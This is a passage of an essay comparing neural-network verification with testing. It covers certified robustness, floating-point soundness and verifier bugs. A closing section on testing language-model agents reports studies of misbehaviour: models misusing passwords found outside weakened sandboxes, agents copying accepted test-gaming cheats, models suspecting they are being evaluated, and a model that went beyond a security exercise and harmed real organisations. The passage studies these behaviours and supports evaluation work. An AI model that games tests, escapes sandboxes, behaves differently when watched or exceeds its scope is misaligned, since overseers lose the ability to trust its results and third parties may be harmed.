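The provable radius around the remote point $(100, 0)$ is almost twice the radius around the familiar point. It stops growing along this line because $y$ no longer depends on $x_1$ there, which makes this one of the rare directions the theorem excludes. Around $(100, -50)$, the radius is nearly 100 times the radius around the familiar point. Around $(100, 50)$, the network gives the opposite answer and is almost as stable, although nothing in the training data shows which answer is right.

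For images, the theorem is better read as a warning than as a prediction, because pixel values can't leave the range from 0 to 1, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, and inputs that are "sufficiently far" away may not exist within that range. They therefore also tested networks on unrelated pictures. Networks trained on handwritten digits usually had a larger certified radius for a digit than for a letter, a Japanese character or a piece of clothing, as one would hope, doing so in 78% to 94% of comparisons. For most traffic-sign networks, the sign had the larger radius in only 55% to 60% of comparisons with small photographs of animals and vehicles, which is little better than chance.

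One traffic-sign network did much worse. Its developers had also trained it on unrelated pictures to make it less confident about them. A sign had a larger certified radius than an unrelated photograph in just 18.9% of comparisons, so the photographs usually got the stronger guarantee. The network's ordinary confidence score correctly separated signs from the photographs in 97.9% of comparisons. Franco and colleagues recommend using certificates together with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. This is sensible, but the detectors need testing too, because standard ones scored between 54% and 74% against the same photographs on the other traffic-sign networks.

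### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it used exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which means that a verifier's proofs hold for the exact network, from practical soundness, which means that they hold for every output the deployed program can produce.

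Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In the common double-precision format, the next number after $2^{53}$ is $2^{53} + 2$, so the computer has to round $2^{53} + 1$. If it rounds down, then

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

The exact answer is 1 in either order. Precision can also change the result, since $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

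A chip that adds many numbers in parallel may not add them in the same order every time, and the order can also depend on the software library or on how many inputs the chip processes together. Some verifiers round their bounds outward, so the bounds always include the exact result and the result for the order that the verifier uses. But Szász and colleagues prove that a different order can give a result outside these bounds. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results about how some specially built networks would behave once deployed.

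For networks that nobody has tampered with, the danger is much smaller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in three ordinary image classifiers that ran in 32-bit arithmetic. They existed, but the search found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii people normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found none. (These radii are straight-line distances between whole images, so they aren't comparable with limits on single pixels.)

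Murray also developed a certificate that accounts for rounding. The underlying method calculates a number $L$ that limits how fast the lead of the winning class can shrink as the input changes. If the lead at $x$ is $m$, exact arithmetic requires $m > L\epsilon$ for a certificate with radius $\epsilon$. Murray's version requires

$$m > L\epsilon + E,$$

where $E$ limits the effect of rounding on the lead anywhere within the radius. Checking an image takes a few milliseconds on a laptop, fast enough to use in production.

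How much the correction lowers certified accuracy depends on the network. Certified accuracy fell from 95.40% to 95.31% for handwritten digits, but from 35.95% to 27.52% for small photographs. The corrected figures required extra measurements before release, without which the result for photographs was 16.96%. With 64-bit numbers, the correction did not lower certified accuracy, but with 16-bit numbers, the method could not certify any images. This limitation is serious because many production systems use 16-bit formats for speed.

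The method also doesn't cover fused operations, in which a chip merges several steps, or code written for particular hardware. Szász and colleagues suggest keeping the production environment fixed instead. If the order, precision and rounding of every operation are known and never vary, a verifier can perform the same steps and its bounds will be practically sound. Neither approach would detect a server that sends requests to the wrong machine.

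### Bounds on the production error rate

Some researchers try to bound the average error in production directly, without a proof for each input. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give the bound

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \rho L.$$

Here $\rho$ is a limit on the Wasserstein distance between development and production inputs, the smallest average distance the development inputs would have to move to match the production distribution. $L$ limits how fast the network's loss can change as an input moves, and a verifier can help calculate $L$. The loss has to change gradually, so the bound doesn't apply directly to an error count, which jumps from 0 to 1.

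The bound assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't apply if a bank redefines suspicious payments. Developers also need a value for $\rho$. They can estimate it from production inputs, which they may not have before release, or choose it themselves, but then the guarantee covers only shifts up to that size.

Even with these assumptions, the bound is false as stated. A classifier that labels every tissue sample healthy has a constant output, so $L = 0$, and the bound implies that its error can't increase under any covariate shift. But if the malignant samples are exactly those above a certain darkness, and their share rises from 1% to 20%, the classifier's error also rises from 1% to 20%. The proof accounts for differences in the network's output between two inputs, but not for differences in their correct labels.

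A corrected bound for losses between 0 and 1 is

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \rho\,(L + L_Y),$$

where $L_Y$ limits how fast the label probabilities change from one input to another. No verifier can calculate $L_Y$ from the network's weights, because it is a fact about tissue, not about the network. In the example, the label switches abruptly at one level of darkness, so no finite $L_Y$ exists.

For images, the correction hardly matters because the original term $\rho L$ is already too large. Suppose every pixel value in every photograph rises by 0.1, and a correctly classified cat photograph and dog photograph typically differ by 0.3 per value. The loss for the label "cat" must rise from nearly 0 on the cat to nearly 1 on the dog, across a distance three times the size of the brightness change. $\rho L$ is then at least about $0.1/0.3$, so the bound allows the average loss to rise by about 33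 percentage points after a modest change in brightness. The corrected bound is more promising for a network with a few physical inputs, if the label probabilities change gradually and the expected shift is small compared with the distance between inputs that need different answers.

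## What each method adds to the other

Testing gives a lower bound on the number of inputs on which a network fails, and verification gives an upper bound. Every failure that a tester finds is real, so the true number is at least that high. A sound proof rules out failures on every input it covers, so failures can occur only on the remaining inputs. Developers who use both methods on the same set of inputs get a range for the number of failures, which they can narrow by finding more failures or by proving that more inputs are safe.

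### Lower and upper bounds

Let $S$ be a finite set of inputs, and let $N$ be the unknown number of them on which a network violates its specification. If testers have found $k$ different violations, and a verifier has proved the specification for every input in a subset $T$, then

$$k \le N \le |S| - |T|.$$

More testing can only raise $k$, and more proofs can only enlarge $T$. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that security depends on the upper bound on the number of failures. An engineer who has found $n$ failures knows that there are at least that many, but wants to be confident that there are no more.

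Researchers usually count original images rather than individual altered versions. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a network correctly classifies both the original and every altered version in that image's perturbation set. For image $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if the network meets this condition, let $c_i$ be 1 if a sound verifier has proved that $r_i = 1$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the network correctly classifies the original and every altered version that an attack tried. Each is 0 otherwise.

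If $c_i = 1$, then $r_i = 1$, because a sound verifier never proves a false property. If $r_i = 1$, then $a_i = 1$, because the attack chooses only from the perturbation set. So $c_i \le r_i \le a_i$ for every image, and averaging over the images gives

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Suppose a network misclassifies 150 of 1,000 images, and an attack makes it misclassify another 100. A verifier proves that 620 of the remaining 750 are robust and runs out of time on the other 130. Robust accuracy is then between 62% and 75%. The attack alone would have given 75%, which may be too high; Kohli and colleagues warn that adversarial testing often overestimates how well a model meets its specification. The verifier alone would have given 62%, and a reader could easily mistake the other 38% for failures, although about a third of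 those images are undecided. A stronger attack may lower the 75%, and a better verifier may raise the 62%, until the two figures meet when all 130 undecided images are settled.

The same calculation works for two real networks that classify small photographs. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and report the first three figures for each network. The last column follows from those figures if we assume that the verifier found an error on every image where it neither finished a proof nor timed out.

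| Network, trained for changes of 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher. But the ranges overlap, so the wider network could be more robust and just harder to verify. A developer who looks only at certified accuracy can therefore choose the less robust network because it is easier to verify.

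### A thousand night images

The range of 62% to 75% describes 1,000 particular images. If they are a random sample of daytime driving, it also describes future daytime images, give or take about three points at each end. For night images the range is still 0% to 100%. If 40% of production images show night scenes, robust accuracy in production lies between

$$0.6 \times 62\% + 0.4 \times 0\% = 37.2\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 75\% + 0.4 \times 100\% = 85\%.$$

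Running the verifier longer on the daytime images can't help much, because night accounts for 40 of the 48 points between the two figures. The developers have to collect and label night images, then attack and verify them. Suppose 1,000 night images yield 300 proofs, 450 errors and 250 undecided cases. Robust accuracy at night is then between 30% and 55%, and the range for production narrows to between 49.2% and 67%.

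### Searching for a counterexample first

One counterexample is enough to show that a property is false, and any time a verifier spends trying to prove a false property is wasted. Many verifiers therefore test the network first. NNV, for example, starts by running the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. If none of them violates the property, it calculates loose bounds on the output, then tighter ones, and uses exact analysis only if these bounds don't settle the question.

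In the example above, suppose an attack takes two seconds per image and the verifier may run for up to 100 seconds on each. Attacking the 850 correctly classified images takes 28 minutes. The attack succeeds on 100 of them, so the verifier can skip those images, which cuts up to 2.8 hours from its running time.

In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, the entry that never splits a region, found 1,007 counterexamples with a simple search. That was 85% as many as the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, found, but SuperSimple produced only about a quarter as many proofs. So finding failures was mostly easier than proving there were none, and α,β-CROWN's more complex methods mattered more for the proofs.

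The one clear exception was a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, where SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45. A verifier can therefore also be better at finding counterexamples, although the results don't show how much of its advantage came from splitting and how much from a stronger initial search.

### Turning failures into specifications

A proof needs a specification, and testing is one of the few ways to learn which specifications are missing. Suppose testers find that a network misreads road signs in photographs taken in fog. If the fog formula from the previous section gives pictures close to those photographs, the developers can use it to write the missing specification, which requires the network's answers to stay correct for every fog density from 0 to 0.3. After retraining the network, they can use a verifier to try to prove that it meets this specification.

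The proof covers inputs that a list of tests would leave out. A network could pass at densities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and still fail between 0.13 and 0.16. If the verifier returns a counterexample in that range, the developers can add it to their test suite and rerun it on every later version.

### Proving the critical region and testing the rest

Developers can prove a property for only the inputs that random testing rarely reaches. Suppose a network sets a car's acceleration from the measured distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and must never accelerate when that distance is below 10 meters. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that it accelerates on fewer than one in 1,000 of these short-distance inputs takes 3,000 tests without a failure. If such inputs make up one in 10,000 in production, getting that many from random driving data would take about 30 million inputs. A proof covering all distances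 below 10 meters needs no data, and a verifier has a good chance of completing it because the network takes only two input values.

The developers can then spend their tests elsewhere. If $A$ is a region where they have proved a property, and $n$ independent production inputs from outside $A$ show no violation, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate of violations is about

$$Q(\text{outside } A) \times \frac{3}{n}.$$

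A proof that covers 90% of production inputs lowers the bound by a factor of ten, but a proof that covers only 1 input in 10,000 hardly changes it. Proving the short-distance rule is still worthwhile, because a violation there could cause a crash.

This proof assumes the measured distance is correct. If the radar reports 30 meters when the car ahead is 8 meters away, the network receives an input outside the proved region. Someone therefore has to test the radar and the car as a whole.

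Collins Aerospace has proposed properties of this kind for networks that estimate how long an aircraft's mechanical parts will last. The company calls correctness and robustness checks a crucial step toward showing that a model has no unintended functions, for which certification authorities expect high-assurance methods. Some of its properties limit how much the estimate may change when certain sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to rise or fall consistently with a reading, or to stay within an expected range under stated conditions. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, so trying to prove the properties also served as a test.

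### Testing the verifiers

The lower bound on robust accuracy can be wrong if the verifier that produced it has a bug. A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) uses this check to determine which of two disagreeing verifiers is faulty. If the network violates the property on the claimed counterexample, the verifier that reported a proof is faulty. Otherwise, the verifier that reported the counterexample is faulty.

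The competition uses the same rule, but rounding complicates it. In 2026 the organizers ran every counterexample in the same software environment. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample got its points, but the result didn't count against another tool's proof. On a benchmark of 50 properties for an adaptive cruise control network, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one property therefore had both a proof and a counterexample, but no tool lost points for it, probably because of the tolerance.

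Comparing verifiers can't expose a false proof if no other tool can find a counterexample. This problem arose in a 2023 competition, when the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a set of vision transformers. The organizers later found the results unsound because of problems with an external program that Marabou relied on.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a set of problems with known counterexamples that are hard to find. They trained small networks to give wrong answers, by a small margin, on certain planted inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else in the perturbation set. They placed the planted inputs near the corners of the set, where every input value has changed by at least 98% of the permitted amount. Even for an image of five by five pixels, the set has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, corners.

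Zhou and colleagues then attacked each problem from 1,000 starting points, with 5,000 steps each, and ran a second collection of attacks. They discarded the planted counterexamples in any perturbation set where an attack succeeded, which left 206 across 26 networks. A verifier that reports a proof for any of the remaining problems is wrong, because each contains a known counterexample.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported ten false proofs in one of their modes. All ten involved average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of an image by its average. Both tools used the same library to calculate bounds, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When windows overlapped, it calculated bounds for a different network. Comparing the two verifiers wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since they shared it, just as networks trained on the same data can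 share a blind spot. The library's developers have fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, and their exact cause is still unknown.

Passing such a benchmark doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, because one that always returns "unknown" would also pass. Benchmarks therefore also need properties that hold. The designer of the SAT ReLU benchmark turned 100 logic formulas with known answers into networks, so that exactly half of the properties hold. In 2026, four tools got all 100 right.

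A tester can also check a verifier's intermediate results. In the small network used earlier, interval bounds put the first hidden neuron's value between 0.3 and 0.7 for a radius of 0.1. If someone runs the network on an input within that radius and the neuron's value is 0.75, the bounds are wrong, even if the network's final answer is right. The tool ACT makes such comparisons. It still gave wrong answers in the competition, so the check doesn't catch every error.

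Verifiers that analyze a network's program code can account for rounding, but they can also give inconclusive or wrong results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran eight general software verifiers on 912 problems for 900 seconds each. Most results were inconclusive. The paper reports that 3% of all results were wrong, which amounts to about 22% of the definite answers. All but ten of the 225 wrong answers were false alarms, which waste time but don't give false assurance.

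Testing has also improved verification tools for ordinary software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how randomly generated programs helped find and fix 50 bugs in Frama-C, a toolkit for analyzing C programs. Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in Csmith, the program generator. According to the paper, bugs in verifiers may not be very dangerous, because a false proof does harm only if the property is false and somebody relies on the proof. A bug in a research tool may therefore matter little, but it matters more if a manufacturer uses the tool to approve a product. In the long run, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

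### A combined guarantee for the whole system

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-step scheme. Engineers first analyze and test the whole system, largely in simulation, to see how its parts interact. They then analyze the network by itself. During development, they search for wrong decisions and for decisions whose explanation would make no sense to a person, and they attempt a formal proof only if both searches find nothing.

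The system-level step shows which errors matter. A car may mistake a van for a truck and still brake correctly. Failures can also coincide. If a camera network and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, they both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If heavy rain makes both fail, that could rise to once in 100. Bensalem and colleagues therefore recommend using a single error rate for the network only if its failures are unrelated to those of other parts. Otherwise, analysts have to consider individual inputs.

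One approach adds a monitor that checks every input during use, since no network is expected to be safe by itself. The monitor records the network's internal features for past inputs, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. It accepts the network's decision if a new input's features fall in a box of cases that the network got right, and rejects it if they fall in a box of cases that the network got wrong.

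Statistics give each box a guarantee. Suppose the network got a share $\hat e$ of $m$ independent new examples in a box wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, with confidence $1-\delta$ its true error rate there is at most

$$\hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 5 errors in 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is $0.5\% + 3.9\% = 4.4\%$. A second estimate gives the share of future inputs that will fall in any of the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the two estimates into one guarantee for the network in use.

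If the monitor accepts 90% of inputs and the network gets at most 1% of those wrong, undetected errors make up at most 0.9% of all inputs. The other 10% need a fallback, such as a simpler controller, which engineers must also test. A monitor that rejected every input would let no errors through, but it would make the network useless. These figures assume that the examples came from the production distribution. If the examples are all daytime images, the figures don't apply to night images that fall in a good box. In the proposal, the monitors also collect unfamiliar situations during use, and developers turn these into new training data, tests and requirements.

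In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues found that safety standards and guidelines gave only high-level principles for neural networks, so engineers had to work out for themselves what to prove and what to test. They describe established standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft software as concentrating on malfunctions. ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without one, from limited performance or an incomplete specification. A network that misreads snowy signs is this second kind of hazard, since every part of it works as designed.

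### If verifiers were perfect

Verifiers have become much faster, and properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that once took days to check now take less than two minutes. Once a verifier has proved a property over a whole operating region, further tests of that property there can only reveal bugs in the verifier or the deployed software.

Testing would still be necessary even if a perfect verifier could instantly settle any property of any network. Such a verifier would make attack-based tests unnecessary, because it would give exact robust accuracy for any set of labeled images. It would also settle all 130 undecided images in the earlier example. But its results would not cover night images that nobody had collected. Developers would still need people to label images, and they would have to discover that fog matters before they could write a specification for it. They would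 also have to test whether the specification matched real fog and whether production servers ran the network that was verified.

### If proofs seem too narrow

Some developers may reach the opposite conclusion and skip proofs altogether. Proofs can take a lot of computing time. In the measurements on small photographs, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems across six networks, so about 35 days of computing produced no answer. Training for robustness also reduces accuracy. The standard-width network classified 83.54% of ordinary photographs correctly when trained for changes of 2/255, but only 57.19% when trained for 8/255. The proofs would not have prevented failures like the misrouted requests at Anthropic or Waymo's cars driving into construction zones, because faint noise did not cause them. Bensalem and colleagues themselves consider verification a poor option for the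 large models common in industry.

This argument is convincing for a program that sorts vacation photos, but weaker where an attacker can choose the inputs. Many networks that withstood weak attacks failed almost completely against stronger ones. The planted counterexamples show that even millions of attack steps can miss a failure, although Zhou and colleagues trained their networks to make these failures hard to find. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in 2017 that networks were so easy to break that testing was enough to expose their flaws, but that better defenses might change this. Once a network withstands every known attack, running those attacks again can't show whether it is robust or just hard to break.

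Proofs also don't always take long, as SuperSimple's results on malware classifiers showed. Developers can try a quick method on a few hundred examples before deciding whether a longer one is worthwhile. For networks with a few physical inputs, such as those in collision avoidance, a proof can cover every situation within stated limits, including ones too rare or dangerous to test on the road or in the air.

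## Language models and agents outside the test environment

A language model accepts any text, while a network that reads road signs takes one kind of input and chooses from a short list of answers. The best reply from a language model often depends on what the user wanted. Many language models now work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's inputs depend partly on its own earlier actions. Developers can prove far less about such systems than about image classifiers, so they rely more on tests.

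### What developers can still prove

Language models are hard to verify mainly because a small change in wording can change which response is correct. "Delete the old backups" and "Don't delete the old backups" differ by one word and call for opposite actions, while two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. In contrast, a faintly altered photograph of a sloth still shows a sloth, so one answer is correct for every version that a robustness proof covers. The number of possible inputs is a lesser obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5{,}000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, but a robustness proof for one photograph can cover more than $10^{100{,}000}$ altered versions.

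A verifier also needs a precise condition on the output, such as the comparison of scores in the sloth example. Nobody has written a comparable formula for giving honest advice or for doing only what the user asked. Even transformers far smaller than commercial ones are still hard to verify. No existing tool can prove that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is honest or keeps to its instructions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers can't yet guarantee that frontier agents will always behave as intended.

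Verifiers can handle small text classifiers, such as the sentence classifiers with 4,000 parameters in the 2026 competition. Developers use text classifiers, mostly much larger than these, to filter a language model's input. Some filters block prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document or web page to take control of the model.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven such filters. One scored above 0.98 out of 1 on held-out data, using a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figure does not estimate how often the filter would flag harmless prompts in ordinary use. Extra training on harmless prompts that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts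 made in a similar way, but many remained on prompts from other sources. A proof that small changes to a prompt don't alter a filter's answer would not help with harmless prompts that the filter already flags.

Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an agent can pay invoices only through a function that rejects any amount above $500. Engineers can prove from the function's code that it will always reject such amounts, whatever text the model produces. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes similar limits for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The infrastructure restricts which files and network connections the agent can use, whether or not the model follows instructions. Such restrictions limit the damage an agent can do, but the invoice agent could still pay $400 to the wrong supplier.

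### How developers build the tests

The simplest test is a prompt written by hand, with a description of a good answer. It can cover an emergency that rarely comes up in real conversations. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that such prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests.

Testing an agent requires an environment as well as a prompt. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a suite of more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach). Anthropic gave Claude models routine tasks, deliberately weakened the sandboxes, and left something useful just outside, such as a file of passwords. An agent that gets out reaches only a second sandbox with no connection to the real world. Claude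 Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the figure was between 0.6% and 1.6%.

As Exame notes, these rates don't estimate how often such behavior occurs in everyday use, where most tasks contain no such temptation. The rates also depend on the model's instructions. Recent models reached, tried to reach or looked outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but in about 2% or less when their standing instructions described the sandbox and its rules. A business that writes its own instructions for an agent therefore can't assume the developer's failure rate applies to its product.

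Language models can also generate the scenarios. In Petri, an open-source tool, one model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions, and another grades the conversation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a tool on top of Petri to imitate real deployments more closely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes using this tool to test four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The scenarios varied the reason for the research, the type of work, the model's autonomy and whether another model might replace it.

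Companies use simulations for everyday products too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation for customer-service agents that runs 100 conversations in under ten minutes. It exposed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading such calls. The simulation uses stand-ins for tools that change something, such as those that issue refunds, so it can't reveal delays or side effects in the real systems.

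*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, deployment simulation. Researchers take real past conversations without identifying details, cut each one off at a certain point, and let the new model write the next reply. They then count how often it misbehaves in each of 20 categories, such as lying about tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried the method on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they saw any data from its actual use.

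Some categories of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common with GPT-5.4. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that replay correctly predicted the direction of 92% of these changes, compared with 54% for forecasts based on deliberately challenging prompts. Predicting the size of a change was harder. In 8 of 11 categories, replay came closer than assuming the previous rate would continue. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because eleven coin flips give at least eight heads about one time in nine.

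Replay uses something close to a random sample of production inputs, so its failure rates are easier to interpret than those from invented scenarios. But the earlier part of each conversation was produced with an older model. If a new coding agent would have acted differently at the third step, replaying the fortieth step puts it in a situation it would never have reached. Replay also misses people who start using a product because the new model can do more. Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations, though they can start with public chat collections.

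All these methods need a test oracle, and grading an agent is difficult because the agent may pass by exploiting the test. UK AISI used a monitor to look for such cheating and treats the monitor's count as a lower bound, since it may miss cases. OpenAI also has models search past conversations for places where a user's mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior, so the search can find kinds of failure that nobody wrote a test for. Neuron coverage does little to show whether a test suite is complete, because on transformers it rises mainly when a text is new.

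### One agent and many

Developers often test an agent alone, but in production it may read and build on other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this difference in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording each experiment's design and predictions before running it. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

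Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' code, in which code that passed the tests was marked "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that gap could come from the problems, since a faulty test that is easy to satisfy may lead several members of a team to cheat. A later experiment avoided this by directly varying the number of accepted cheats in the record.

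| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-5.6-terra | gpt-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 17% | 9% |
| One | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| Three | 100% | 68% | 94% |

The 44% in the first row is probably due to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence and an empty record, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without the sentence.

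Team size alone had almost no effect. With empty records, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only two of 159 in teams of 256 did. Testers can therefore reproduce much of the problem without running a whole team, by showing a single agent a record containing an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others.

Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. After seeing a cheat in the record, 59 of 172 agents cheated too. A warning from an honest agent was much less effective after a cheat had been accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the record didn't label the cheat.

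The results differ greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

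Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so those experiments don't show how often one would arise in practice. Cheating can also start without a planted example, as in a DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, summarized by the technology site tbreak. After the group had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent's trick for fooling the automatic grader spread through a shared library, and the agents cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by warning others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

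### Benchmarks and real work

Similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar results in daily use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, had top scores similar to those of Anthropic's Claude models on most of the benchmarks OpenAI chose to publish. But feedback from Astra's users was mostly negative. thezvi writes that Astra can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but is bad at working out what the user wanted. Such feedback is not a controlled comparison, so we can't tell from it how large the difference is.

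Two models with the same average over many benchmarks can still differ on the mix of tasks that one employer needs. Real tasks may also require working out what the person wants, which a benchmark question usually makes clear. For example, each task in one set of legal assignments comes with a detailed brief. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed these more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. A law firm whose clients send vague requests can't assume it would see the same advantage.

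The size of a lead also depends on the benchmark. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional assignments more broadly, IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, though Claude Fable 5.2's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. The law firm would learn more from a few dozen of its own tasks, graded by the people who need the work. If a model is good at pleasing AI graders, using another model as the grader could hide the problem the firm wants to find.

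### When a model recognizes a test

Testers ordinarily assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. This assumption is safe for a network that recognizes road signs, because the network cannot tell when it is being tested. But a language model can respond to clues in its input that it is being tested, such as an implausible company or a password file that is suspiciously easy to find.

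UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the model voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

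If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, tests and production differ in a way that is hard to fix. Testers can add fog to a suite that lacks it, but here they would have to add inputs that don't look like tests. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests, but 960 of them look like tests to it. The usual $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. If only the other 40 runs are informative about real use, the bound is 7.5%.

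How misleading the tests are depends on two differences. Let $s_T$ be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and $s_U$ the share of real tasks in which it does. Let $b_1$ be its rate of misbehavior when it suspects a test, and $b_0$ its rate when it doesn't. If tests and real tasks are otherwise alike, the rate of misbehavior is $s_T b_1 + (1-s_T)b_0$ in tests and $s_U b_1 + (1-s_U)b_0$ in use, so

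$$\text{rate in use} - \text{rate in tests} = (s_T - s_U)(b_0 - b_1).$$

A hypothetical model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and 10% of real tasks. It misbehaves 0.5% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Testers would measure a misbehavior rate of about 0.7%, while the rate in real use would be about 4.6%. The gap would disappear if the model suspected a test just as often in real use, or if suspicion didn't affect its behavior. So we can't conclude from the 96% figure alone that the test results are wrong.

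A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 was meant to retrieve data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think nothing is real.

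### Realistic tests, production data and measured effects

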